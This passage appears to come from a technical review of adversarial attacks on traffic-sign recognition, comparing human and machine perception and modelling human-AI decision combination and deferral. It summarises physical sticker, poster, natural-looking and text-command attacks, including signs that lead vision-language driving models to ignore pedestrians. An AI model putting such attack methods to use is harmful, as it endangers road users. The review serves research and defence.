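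People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. The extra noise alone might have caused this, so the researchers also flipped the pattern vertically before adding it to the same picture. The flipped pattern contained just as much noise but caused fewer mistakes. When neither of the two answers on offer was correct, people chose the attacker's target more often than chance. Their perception had changed, so in this limited sense the pictures fooled them. But they had to choose between two answers after a much shorter glimpse than a driver normally gets.

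Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, removed the time pressure. They also changed the task in most of their experiments, telling participants that a machine had labelled a picture and asking them to guess the label. Many of the pictures were abstract patterns that a network had confidently identified as objects. Given the machine's label and a random alternative, participants chose the machine's about 74 per cent of the time. When they had to choose from 48 labels, roughly nine in ten participants still did better than chance.

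Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed these data in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us about Human Vision?* and reported much weaker agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, participants agreed with the machine on only about 10 per cent of the pictures, where chance would give about 2 per cent. The two reports are compatible because random guessing on 48 pictures would match the machine about once, so a participant who matched it five times would count as above chance but disagree with it on the other 43.

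In five new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks depended heavily on which pictures and alternative labels the experimenters chose. If a pattern has curved red lines on white, a participant can choose "baseball" over an unrelated word without thinking that the pattern looks much like a baseball. Agreement fell when the alternative labels also fitted such superficial features. People did not agree with the networks at all on pictures generated by some well-known methods.

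A person can guess a machine's answer without being fooled by the picture. For example, a participant may correctly guess that a network labelled a patch of static as an animal while seeing only static. A safety inspector with this ability might spot a sticker that would confuse a car. An agreement rate of 10 per cent is far too low to rely on for this, though nobody in these experiments had trained for it.

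In a later Google DeepMind study, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), participants had unlimited time to view pairs of pictures and say, for example, which looked more like a cat to them, although neither contained one. They chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 of 255 levels. The researchers think that people and networks both respond to certain statistical patterns in natural images, and that the exact design of the network matters less.

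Adversarial changes can therefore influence people even when they have no time limit, but the measured effect is a slight preference. Judging one vase to be more cat-like than another is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat, which the same change can make a network do. Such a small bias might matter when a driver can barely read a speed limit, but it is unlikely to matter for a sign in plain view.

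The comparison between people and networks is also one-sided. Geirhos and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that researchers can search systematically for images that fool a network but have very limited means of doing so for a person. All the image changes in these studies were optimised to fool machines. People may have weaknesses that nobody has yet found a way to search for.

### Conditions under which people do better

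People's advantage over neural networks depends on the kind of distortion. It is clearest for small adversarial changes, which can completely change a network's answer while barely affecting a person's. User studies with attacked signs test this more directly. For ordinary degradation, the best-supported remaining human lead is under strong blur. In 2021 people also did better on sketches, silhouettes and edge drawings, but these have few equivalents on the road, apart perhaps from a sign seen against a low sun. People never had more than a small lead on low-contrast images.

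A network can beat people on kinds of image damage it was trained on. In the older experiments, people did better when the damage was new to the network. The 2025 results show that this is no longer guaranteed against the best models. It may still hold for a small network in a car, which was trained on far fewer kinds of image, but a designer would have to test that network to find out.

**Viewing time.** Most of these experiments gave people 200 milliseconds to view each image, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people might do better with more time. Dodge and Karam's participants, who set their own pace, did much better than the networks of 2017. Li and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds, but that is already longer than the 1.2 seconds the car in the earlier example has before it must brake.

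**Image size.** The 2021 experiments showed people a much larger image than a driver sees when it is time to brake. The pictures filled three degrees of the visual field, as a sign 75 centimetres wide does from about 14 metres away. The car in the earlier example has to start braking at 41 metres, where the same sign covers only about one degree.

People's recognition can also fail abruptly as an image shrinks. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped pictures or lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer identify the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 71 percentage points on average, while the machines' score on the same images fell by 14. This difference depends on how the images were selected. The researchers had chosen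 them at the point where people failed, and when others chose images at the point where a network failed, the network's score fell more than people's did.

Neither people nor networks are consistently better at recognising small images. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2018) reports that networks beat people on the hard images in CIFAR-10, a common test set of 32-pixel photographs, but not on the easy ones. On the German traffic-sign benchmark, people had trouble mainly with the small signs.

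Participants chose from a fixed list, usually of 10 or 16 options, and, as on the German benchmark, saw no road scene. The experiments therefore did not measure how a real sign's surroundings affect recognition. Surroundings could well give people a further advantage, especially if the sign is partly covered, but they could also mislead people if a temporary sign contradicts what they expect on a familiar road.

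## Attack tests on traffic signs with people as the comparison

Researchers have attacked real traffic signs since 2017, usually by printing stickers or posters and filming the signs from the viewpoint of an approaching car. Most of these tests measure only the machine's performance. A few also show the altered signs to people, which makes it possible to check whether people see them correctly.

### How an alteration changes the answer

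A classifier divides all possible images among its classes. The decision boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal. In the earlier example, a photographed stop sign scored 6 for "stop", 3 for "give way" and 1 for "no entry". If stickers lower the first score by 2 and raise the second by 2, the scores become 4, 5 and 1. The image has crossed the boundary, and softmax now assigns 72 per cent to "give way".

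An attacker looks for changes that greatly alter the network's scores but leave the sign looking much the same to people. Such changes exist because the network adds up contributions from thousands of pixels, so many small shifts in the same direction can outweigh the evidence from a stop sign's octagonal shape and the word on it. A person who sees a stop sign with stickers on it can still use the shape, the colour, the word and the junction to recognise it.

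When a hiding attack makes the car miss a stop sign, the supervising driver has to notice that a symbol or a braking movement is absent. In an appearing attack, the driver can feel the car react to a false sign, but by then the braking has already begun.

### The early sticker attacks and the networks they fooled

In the best-known early attack, from 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier misread it from a range of distances and angles. In the same year, *Rogue Signs* tested printed posters mounted on a pole by driving past at about 10 mph, starting 80 feet away. Its pipeline gave the attacker's chosen answer in 95.74 per cent of the frames with an altered traffic sign, 95.24 per cent of those with an invented sign, and 56.60 per cent of those with an altered logo. These percentages exclude frames in which the detector found nothing.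 The logo is an early example of a non-sign that a machine mistakes for a sign.

Many later papers tested new attacks on the same few classifiers. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, compared five general image networks with three that researchers commonly use for traffic signs. They trained all eight on American and on German signs. One of their two attacks used grey, black or white marks meant to resemble dirt or graffiti, and the other used more conspicuous patterns.

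On digital images of a stop sign and a 30 sign, the smallest of the three sign networks was the easiest to fool. The general networks were mostly harder to fool, although ResNet18 and EfficientNet also gave the answer the attacker wanted in some cases. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the largest sign network, with 16.5 million parameters, was vulnerable, while ShuffleNetV2, with 2.3 million, resisted both attacks.

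The researchers then pinned printed stop signs to a white wall and moved a camera towards them. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each network output the label the attacker intended.

| Network | Training signs | Marks like dirt | Conspicuous pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sign network | American | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Large sign network | American | 52.0 | 61.0 |
| Spatial-transformer network | American | 0.0 | 0.0 |
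| Small sign network | German | 1.7 | 39.1 |
| Large sign network | German | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| Spatial-transformer network | German | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The spatial-transformer network, which can straighten a tilted sign before classifying it, never classified signs with the conspicuous pattern as the attacker intended after training on American signs, but always did after training on German ones. A success rate therefore applies to one attack on one trained network and provides little evidence about stickers in general. Even when the rate is zero, the network may have misclassified the sign in a way the attacker did not intend. The camera test did not include the general networks, so the evidence that they resist attacks comes from digital images of two signs.

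### Hiding a sign from production cars

Wang and colleagues tested whether attacks designed on research models also work on cars on the market. They borrowed or rented four cars, which they call C1 to C4, from a list of five models from 2023 and 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. To protect the manufacturers, they do not match the labels to models or name the one they left out.

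They reproduced three published hiding attacks, including the 2018 stickers, and designed each against two research models. This gave six versions for every combination of car and sign. They drove each car towards the altered sign three times at 5 mph on a rooftop car park. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when it should have. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

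| Car | Sign | Attack versions that worked | Remembers a sign after it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67 per cent. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6 per cent on research models that the attacks were not designed for. Both successful combinations were against the stop-sign function of C2, and both worked in all three runs. One of them used a version of the 2018 stickers, which had a reported success rate of only 18.9 per cent on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

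Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason for the low rate, but differences between the cars' recognition software must matter too. In the paper's table, C1 did not keep any sign in memory when it was hidden for 20 seconds or longer, yet all six attacks failed on that car. C2 has the memory and was the only car that the attacks fooled.

The test speed probably favoured the cars. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50 metres to the sign, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has far more chances to detect the sign. Three runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works half the time, since such an attack would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but they counted every car from five brands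 after testing only one model from each of four.

A hiding attack that counts as a failure can still be dangerous. Wang and colleagues count an attack on a stop sign as a failure if the car displays the sign at any time before passing it. When they tested the 2018 attack on the research model it was designed for, it hid the sign in nearly every frame at distances of 20 to 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres. A car would therefore usually detect the sign before passing it, and the estimated success rate for the whole approach falls from 56.8 to 6.6 per cent. But a car travelling at 35 mph needs about 20 metres for an emergency stop, so if it first detects the sign at 8 metres, it can't stop before entering the junction.

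### Making production cars see a sign that is not there

The same memory makes attacks that create false signs more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for a 2019 method that has a hiding and an appearing version. Against models the method was not designed for, the estimated success rate per approach was 12.4 per cent for the hiding version and 64.2 per cent for the appearing version.

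Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested false signs on two production cars. They used an image generator to produce pictures that look like street art or advertising but a detector identifies as a chosen traffic sign. One picture has a ghost where the word would be on a stop sign. For each car, they placed a poster ahead of the vehicle or to its side and drove past ten times on a sunny afternoon. The car's display showed a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" warning in 97 per cent of the runs.

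The contrast with the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks fits the memory calculation, but the comparison is not controlled, because the attacks, the signs and perhaps the cars differed. Two of the researchers worked on both studies, and no independent group has yet confirmed the result on other cars.

Ma and colleagues also filmed their posters at distances of up to 30 metres. A research detector registered a stop sign in 85.4 per cent of frames in sunshine, 74.7 per cent under cloud and 47.8 per cent at night. For the 5 km/h limit, the detection rate stayed above 96 per cent in all three conditions. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the false stop sign in all ten runs, while three versions of older attacks never made it stop.

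The researchers attribute this difference to range, since their poster worked from 30 metres and the 2019 attack from only about 15. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 35 mph that detects a false stop sign at 30 metres has to brake at about 4 metres per second squared to stop at the sign, which is harder than comfortable but possible. At 15 metres it would have to brake at about 8, more than the emergency braking in that example. A false sign that works from farther away is therefore more likely to make the car stop with traffic behind it.

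### People and detectors on the same altered signs

Ma and colleagues showed 121 people pictures from their own attack and from older attacks, and asked whether each picture contained a real sign of the type in question. The table compares the participants' answers with the results of eight research detectors, which the researchers tested on digitally placed copies of stop-sign attacks.

| Picture | People who saw a real sign (%) | Detectors that saw a stop sign, average (%) |
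|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sign | 90 | not reported |
| 2024 attack with the word "STOP" | 68 | 45.8 |
| 2024 attack without the word | 26 | 15.3 |
| 2019 pixel-pattern attack | 21 | 17.0 |
| Attack by Ma and colleagues | 21 | 82.7 |

In the last row, four out of five people did not see a real sign where the detectors usually did, a difference that a human second reader could exploit. A person would have been much less help with the 2024 attack that contained the word, because most people also saw a sign. That picture therefore hardly meets the definition of an adversarial example.

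In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues tested which features people and a detector rely on. They generated versions of a stop sign with the shape, colour, text or pattern removed, and one version with all four removed. They made three pictures of each version and asked 100 people whether they recognised a stop sign.

| Removed feature | People who recognised a stop sign (%) | Detector's recognition rate (%) |
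|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35 | 62 |
| Colour | 28 | 69 |
| Text | 19 | 82 |
| Pattern | 37 | 71 |
| All four | 16 | 54 |

Removing the text affected people most. Only 19 per cent recognised the sign without it, slightly more than the 16 per cent who reported a stop sign when all four features were removed. Among the single changes, the detector did best without the text and worst without the octagonal shape. This suggests that people recognise a stop sign mainly by its text, while the detector depends more on its outline and colour.

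The numbers support only a weaker conclusion. Removing any one feature left people below 40 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary signs in the other study, so the pictures must have looked odd in ways unrelated to the missing feature. With three pictures per feature, one unusual picture could shift a result considerably. The researchers had also optimised every picture until a detector saw a stop sign in it, so the machine's column shows how well an attack can make up for a missing feature, not how well the detector would recognise a real sign whose word had worn away.

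Text also affects machine recognition. In the comparison of attacks, the version with the word "STOP" scored three times as high with the detectors as the version without it.

Whether a person is right to answer "no" depends on what the object is. The 81 per cent who did not recognise a stop sign without text avoided the detector's mistake if the object is a poster on a wall, but missed a real sign if it is a stop sign whose word has faded. In the second case the detector could correct the person, and a team that always believes the person would drive through the junction without stopping. Neither experiment showed people a real damaged sign at a real junction, where its position would probably have helped them recognise it.

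### Leaves, snow and shadows

Alterations that look natural can also fool a classifier. Etim and Szefer (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, digitally placed a maple, oak or poplar leaf on photographs of five American signs. The classifier misread 10 of the 15 combinations of leaf and sign. It took the merge sign for a pedestrian crossing with about 97 per cent confidence whichever leaf was used. It misread the stop sign only with the maple leaf and read the yield sign correctly with all three.

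In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), Etim and Szefer did the same with nine generated patches of snow on five signs from Google Street View. The classifier got 43 of the 45 combinations wrong. Depending on the patch, it classified the stop sign as a yield sign, a signal warning, or a speed limit of 25 or 45.

These figures do not estimate how often a fallen leaf or a snowstorm would cause an error. For each combination, the researchers searched many positions for the one that misled the classifier most, so a single bad position among hundreds counts as a success. Some of the leaf patches could cover half the sign. The researchers also used only the small network for American signs, which Pavlitska and colleagues found to be the easiest to fool. The results do show that a sign can cause a confident error without appearing tampered with, so a maintenance crew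 or a remote assistant who looks for suspicious stickers would miss it.

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes other attacks that imitate rust or use shadows, projectors and lasers. Attacks that use light leave no trace on the sign, so the cause is hard to establish afterwards, but they need equipment and suitable lighting. Ji and colleagues' own method puts a printed pattern along the edge of the sign and leaves the number or symbol uncovered. They report success rates of up to 90 per cent. The method relies on people looking mainly at the middle of a sign, which is consistent with the importance of text in Ma and colleagues' experiment.

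### Written words that mislead vision-language models

Vision-language models may resist the older attacks better. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that they are highly robust to unseen kinds of altered signs, and uses them to train a smaller network that is fast enough for a car. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP was the most accurate model on nine of ten sign collections kept out of its training. But because these models connect pictures with words, an attacker can mislead them with ordinary writing.

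CLIP, for instance, may identify an object as whatever a handwritten label on it says. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26 per cent on average. It also cites work that traces the weakness to particular components in CLIP's image encoder. That work found the weakness in both small and large versions, so training a bigger model is unlikely to remove it.

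Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, placed signs with short commands in view of systems that use a vision-language model to decide what a vehicle should do. One system, DriveLM, answers a series of questions about the scene before choosing an action. In one scene, pedestrians were crossing in front of the car while a bystander held up a sign. When the sign read "Go Onward" or "Proceed", DriveLM, running on GPT-4o, still correctly decided to stop. When the researchers changed only the colours of the "Proceed" sign, it decided to drive on.

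Burbano and colleagues searched for effective wording, colours and positions, then misled DriveLM in 81.8 per cent of simulated cases and a physical robotic vehicle in at least 87 per cent of cases. The attack also worked in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English. These percentages may not apply to models newer than GPT-4o.

Stickers on a stop sign can make a classifier mistake it for a different sign. In *CHAI*, the model reads the words correctly but treats a stranger's sign as a command. More accurate perception would not prevent this error. A person's advantage would come from knowing who may direct traffic and from giving more weight to the pedestrians than to the sign. This advantage is plausible for a "Proceed" sign at an occupied crossing, but less certain for a home-made "Road closed, turn left" board, which many drivers would also follow. Burbano and colleagues designed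 their signs to be readable by people but list no test of how people would respond to them.

People can also read text that a model overlooks. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) reports that vision-language models read only one of two overlaid layers of text when both are legible. The pictures were not of road signs, but a temporary notice printed over an old one might cause a similar problem.

### How often researchers measured the effect on people

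Pavlitska and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and Etim and Szefer (in two papers) describe altered signs as inconspicuous or harmless to human viewers. Ma and colleagues tested this on people, but the other four papers do not list such a test among their contributions. Pavlitska and colleagues restrict the colours so that the marks should look like dirt, Ji and colleagues match the patch to the sign's colour and texture, and Etim and Szefer assert that drivers naturally ignore snow. These assumptions are reasonable for a small sticker or a single leaf, but much weaker for a patch that covers half the sign. Five papers are too few to estimate how common the practice is.

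Tests with people are older than most attacks on signs. For *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), researchers recruited 349 people online to look at handwritten digits, some altered to fool a network. In the main part of the experiment, people identified 95 per cent of the altered digits correctly. The researchers acknowledged that a large enough change would make people misread the digits too.

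That paper went further and concluded that people cannot perceive the alterations. Zhou and Firestone tested this in an experiment in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, using 100 altered digits. They asked participants which wrong digit the machine had classified each one as, and 89 per cent of participants did better than chance. People could evidently see the alterations, even if these did not change how they read the digits themselves.

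The usual claim thus combines two statements that need separate tests. The evidence supports the first, that most people still identify a lightly altered digit, but contradicts the second, that they don't notice the alteration. For traffic signs, Ma and colleagues' results fit neither statement well, since 21 per cent of people took the non-sign for a real sign and only 41 per cent thought the picture likely to appear in daily life.

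Any such test needs the human error rate on ordinary signs as its baseline. One in ten of Ma and colleagues' participants did not accept an ordinary sign as real. In *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024), people who saw the standard designs averaged 94 per cent, after the researchers had excluded ten low scorers and shown everyone a legend.

Ma and colleagues asked about a "real" sign, so a participant who recognised a stop sign but thought someone had tampered with it could reasonably have answered no, even though a driver who thought the same would probably stop. Participants also knew from the question which sign to look for, whereas a driver has to notice the sign unprompted, in the second or so before braking must begin. A more realistic test would show genuine, altered and false signs in their surroundings for about a second and ask people what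 they would do.

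## Mathematics of combining two judgements

When a person and a machine read a sign differently, the team needs a rule for settling on one answer. The rule can weigh both answers every time, or it can use deferral, in which the person is asked only in some cases. Both approaches depend on the machine's confidence score, which an attack on the sign can distort.

### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

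A team that picks one of its members' answers can be right only where at least one member is right. On the 12,630 test images of the German benchmark, the committee of networks had an error rate of 0.54 per cent and the best person had one of 0.78 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would misread a share of

0.0054 × 0.0078 = 0.000042

of the images, or about half an image in the whole test set. Full independence is unlikely, because a tiny or blurred picture is hard for everyone. With a kappa of 0.068, the error consistency that Geirhos and colleagues found between people and a standard network, both would fail on about six images. If the person misread every image that the committee misread, both would fail on all 68, and a human partner could add nothing.

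Even if their errors were independent, the committee and the person would disagree on about 166 images, with the committee right on 98 and the person on 68. Settling these disagreements by coin toss would leave about 83 mistakes, more than the committee makes alone. A rule for choosing between them beats the committee only if it picks the right one in more than 59 per cent of the disagreements.

A weighted vote between two members always goes to the one with more weight, so the team is never more accurate than that member. To do better, the rule needs information about the particular image, and the machine's probabilities are the obvious source.

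### Weighing both answers

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, developed a rule for a person who gives a single answer, h, and a machine that gives a list of probabilities, m. The team wants the probability of each class y in light of both. Bayes' theorem gives

P(y | h, m) ∝ P(h | y, m) × P(y | m)

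where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is hard to estimate, because it asks how people answer for every possible machine output. Kerrigan and colleagues therefore assume that, among images of the same true class, the person's answer is unrelated to the machine's output. This leaves

P(y | h, m) ∝ P(h | y) × P(y | m)

The combined probability of class y is proportional to the machine's probability for y times the chance that a person gives the observed answer when y is true. That chance comes from a confusion matrix, a table of how often people give each answer for each true class.

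The machine's probabilities need calibration first, since neural networks tend to be overconfident. Kerrigan and colleagues raise each probability to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature, and rescale the results to sum to one. A temperature above 1 makes the machine less confident without changing which class it ranks first.

Suppose the calibrated machine gives the highest probability to a speed limit sign, but a person says the sign is a stop sign. The person is right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over the other classes.

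| True class | Machine's probability | Chance that the person says "stop" | Product | Team's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.28500 | 0.942 |
| Speed limit | 0.65 | 0.025 | 0.01625 | 0.054 |
| Yield | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.00125 | 0.004 |

The team chooses "stop" with a probability of about 0.94, although the machine alone would have chosen the speed limit.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with human labels, and ImageNet-16H, a set of noisy photographs in 16 classes. They drew one human answer at random for each image. The table gives error rates in per cent for two of their networks. The last column shows how often the human and the network would both be wrong if their errors were independent.

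| Images | Network | Person | Team | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 6.10 | 4.62 | 2.85 | 0.28 |
| ImageNet-16H | 11.1 | 9.99 | 6.62 | 1.11 |

The team made clearly fewer mistakes than either member, but six to ten times as many as expected if the members' mistakes were independent. Some were mistakes that both members made, and the rest were disagreements in which the rule chose the wrong answer.

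Ten labelled images were enough to fit a rule for combining the two judgements that beat both the person and the network. The researchers needed so few because they started from sensible guesses that the person is about as accurate as the network and that the network is overconfident. When they used only the network's top answer instead of its probabilities, the combination did not outperform the person and the network on CIFAR-10H, and it needed many labelled images to do so on ImageNet-16H.

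The rule can occasionally exceed the ceiling, because it can choose a class that neither member ranked first. Traffic signs leave some room for this. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reports that its winning committee made 68 errors, and that the right answer was the committee's second choice in over 80 per cent of them.

### When an attacked machine overrules the person

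Now suppose the stop sign has been altered so that the machine gives the speed limit a probability of 0.999 and the other two classes 0.0005 each. The same person again says "stop".

| True class | Machine's probability | Chance that the person says "stop" | Product | Team's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.0005 | 0.95 | 0.000475 | 0.019 |
| Speed limit | 0.999 | 0.025 | 0.024975 | 0.981 |
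| Yield | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.000013 | 0.0005 |

The combined judgement is a speed limit, with a probability of only about 0.02 for "stop". When the person's errors and the machine's remaining probability are both spread evenly over the other signs, the rule chooses the machine's answer if its confidence is higher than the person's accuracy, and the person's answer if it is lower. So if a person who is right 95 per cent of the time disagrees with a machine that reports more than 95 per cent confidence, the rule chooses the machine's answer.

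Kerrigan and colleagues showed the same effect experimentally. They changed only a network's temperature, which varied its confidence but not its answers or accuracy. The team's error rate approached the network's own when the network was overconfident, and the person's when it was underconfident. The team did better with the calibrated network than in either case.

Calibration on clean images does not protect against an attack. When a classifier is 99.9 per cent confident about an ordinary sign, it may well be right 999 times in 1,000, so the combined judgement should follow it over a person who errs once in 20. If signs have been altered to produce that confidence, the classifier may never be right, and the person's answer has the least influence just when it is most valuable.

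Several changes could help, though each has a price.

Scaling the machine's confidence with a temperature of about 2.1 would lower it from 0.999 to 0.95, the point at which the machine's and the person's judgements balance. But the same temperature would apply to clean signs, where the team would then follow the person's mistakes more often. An attacker could also aim for a confidence of 0.99999.

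Designers could allow for attacks by including the possibility that the machine's output is worthless. If an attacked output carried no information about the true class, the team in this example would choose "stop" only if the prior probability of an attack were at least about 7 per cent. With a person as accurate as the best one on the German benchmark, 1 per cent would be enough. Attacks are presumably much rarer than that, so the system would need some evidence about the particular sign, such as readings that conflict from frame to frame.

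A person's average accuracy of 95 per cent includes hard images, so their confidence in a particular answer also matters. If records showed that people were right 99.95 per cent of the time when they said they were sure, a confident "stop" would raise the team's probability that the sign is a stop sign to about 0.67.

If a map were added as a third source and also recorded a stop sign, the probability of "stop" would rise to 0.42, assuming the map is right as often as the person and its errors are unrelated to those of the other two. The team would still choose the speed limit, but by a small enough margin to justify slowing down.

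Engineers can also calibrate on altered signs, which helps to the extent that future alterations resemble the ones they used.

### How closely matched the two members must be

Kerrigan's rule uses one human answer without a confidence rating. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) added human confidence and dropped the assumption of independence in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They took 1,200 photographs in 16 everyday classes and distorted each at four levels of phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image. The 145 participants gave 28,997 answers to the resulting 4,800 images and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five standard networks classified the same images. Each network had four versions, which differed in how much they were trained on the noise.

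In the model, each member has a hidden score for every class, and the correct class tends to score higher. Two members' scores may be correlated, so an image that looks like a bear to one also looks somewhat like a bear to the other. At the lowest noise level, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

The table shows the percentage accuracy of pairs of one person and one network, averaged over the five networks. The correction for typical errors serves as the confusion matrix.

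| Information that the rule used | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both confidences and a correction for typical errors | 93.3 | 90.6 | 85.0 | 74.8 |
| The same without the person's confidence | 92.8 | 90.2 | 84.4 | 73.8 |
| The same without the machine's confidence | 91.1 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| The two answers alone | 89.5 | 85.8 | 76.9 | 63.6 |

Confidence and error correction added about 4 percentage points at the lowest noise level and 11 at the highest. The machine's confidence contributed most, partly because it covers all 16 classes, while a person rates only the class they chose. The person's three-step rating contributed about as much as the error correction and takes only a moment to collect.

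Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity more strictly than usual, requiring a person and a machine together to outperform a pair of people and also a pair of machines. For a carmaker, the comparison with two machines matters more, because a second network is cheaper than a person and responds immediately.

Whether a mixed pair passes this test depends on the gap in ability and on the correlations. Let d_H and d_M be the strengths of the person and the machine, meaning how far the correct class stands out in each one's scores relative to the noise. Let ρ be the correlation between two members' scores. The strength of a pair, r, then follows from

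two people: r² = 2d_H² / (1 + ρ_HH)

two machines: r² = 2d_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)

person and machine: r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ_HM d_H d_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)

The pair with the largest r is the most accurate. Steyvers and colleagues give typical correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two machines. With these values, the person-machine pair is the most accurate only if the machine has at least 79 per cent of the person's strength and the person has at least 72 per cent of the machine's.

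On a 16-class task, a person who is right 90 per cent of the time needs a machine that is right at least 76 per cent of the time. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time needs a person who is right at least 69 per cent of the time. If both score 90 per cent, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 97 per cent for a person and a machine together, 94 for two people and 93 for two machines. These predictions are optimistic because a real person doesn't report a score for every class.

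If the errors of people and machines were completely uncorrelated, the weaker member of a pair would need only 40 to 50 per cent of the other's strength to help. The experiments agree with the theory that the useful range of relative strength is fairly narrow. Across 320 comparisons, mixed pairs did better mainly when the person and machine were similarly accurate. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest network, was not always better than pairing two people.

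A less accurate partner can therefore still be worth having, but only if its accuracy falls within a certain range. An attack that alters signs can push a machine's accuracy from 99 per cent to nearly zero, far outside that range. The correlations and accuracies that justified the team on clean signs no longer apply.

### When to ask the person

Both combination rules need a human answer for every image. A car that passes hundreds of signs can't ask about each one, so designers use deferral instead. The machine should pass a case to the person when

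P(person wrong) + c < P(machine wrong)

where c is the cost of asking, measured on the same scale as a wrong reading. In the ordinary example above, the machine's best answer had a probability of 0.65, so its expected error is 0.35. The person's is 0.05. If asking costs as much as a tenth of a mistake, the total is 0.15 and the machine should ask. If the car is so close to the sign that the answer would come too late to be of use, c exceeds any possible gain and asking is pointless.

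An older approach, rejection learning, ignores differences in human ability. It applies the same penalty every time the machine defers to a human, so the machine passes on any image for which its confidence falls below a fixed threshold. This works well on clean signs. Cireşan and colleagues found that excluding the 1 per cent of images on which their committee's confidence was below 0.51 reduced its error rate from 0.54 to 0.24 per cent. Excluding the 6.67 per cent below 0.94 left only one error.

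That second threshold would send about 840 images to a person. At the best person's average error rate, this would add six or seven mistakes, for a total of about eight instead of 68. The true total would probably be higher, because images that are difficult for the machine are often difficult for people too.

A fixed threshold can also send the wrong cases to the person. On the German benchmark, the best person made about three times as many mistakes on speed limits as the committee did. So even when the committee was unsure, it might have been more reliable than a person looking at the same blurred digits. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example, in which a model is unsure about an unusual type of melanoma but the doctor is even worse at spotting it.

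### Training a deferral rule

Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which the machine learns from past cases where the person tends to be right. For each training case, they minimise

(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × (person's loss + γ)

where s is 1 if the machine passes the case on and 0 if it decides, and γ is a penalty for asking. Rejection learning has the same form, with a constant in place of the person's loss.

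Two methods were used to train the machine to defer to a person. The simpler one takes a trained yes-or-no classifier and searches for two thresholds, and the machine defers when its score falls between them. Because this method uses only the machine's score, it can't learn that a person is weak on a particular group of cases. The other method trains a second output that takes the case itself as input and estimates whether to defer.

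The tests used court and health records and simulated decision-makers. In one test, the researchers reversed 30 per cent of the simulated person's decisions about one group. The trained rule then sent the simulated person fewer cases from that group and more from the group they judged reliably. The best combination outperformed both the machine and the simulated person, even though the simulated person was less accurate overall than the machine.

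Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned deferral into an extra class. A network that recognises 43 signs gets a 44th output for "ask the person", and the softmax covers all 44. Writing q for these outputs, the loss on each training image is

−log q(true class) − log q(ask)

with the second term included only if the person got that image right. Every image therefore teaches the network the correct class, and those that the person read correctly also teach it to ask.

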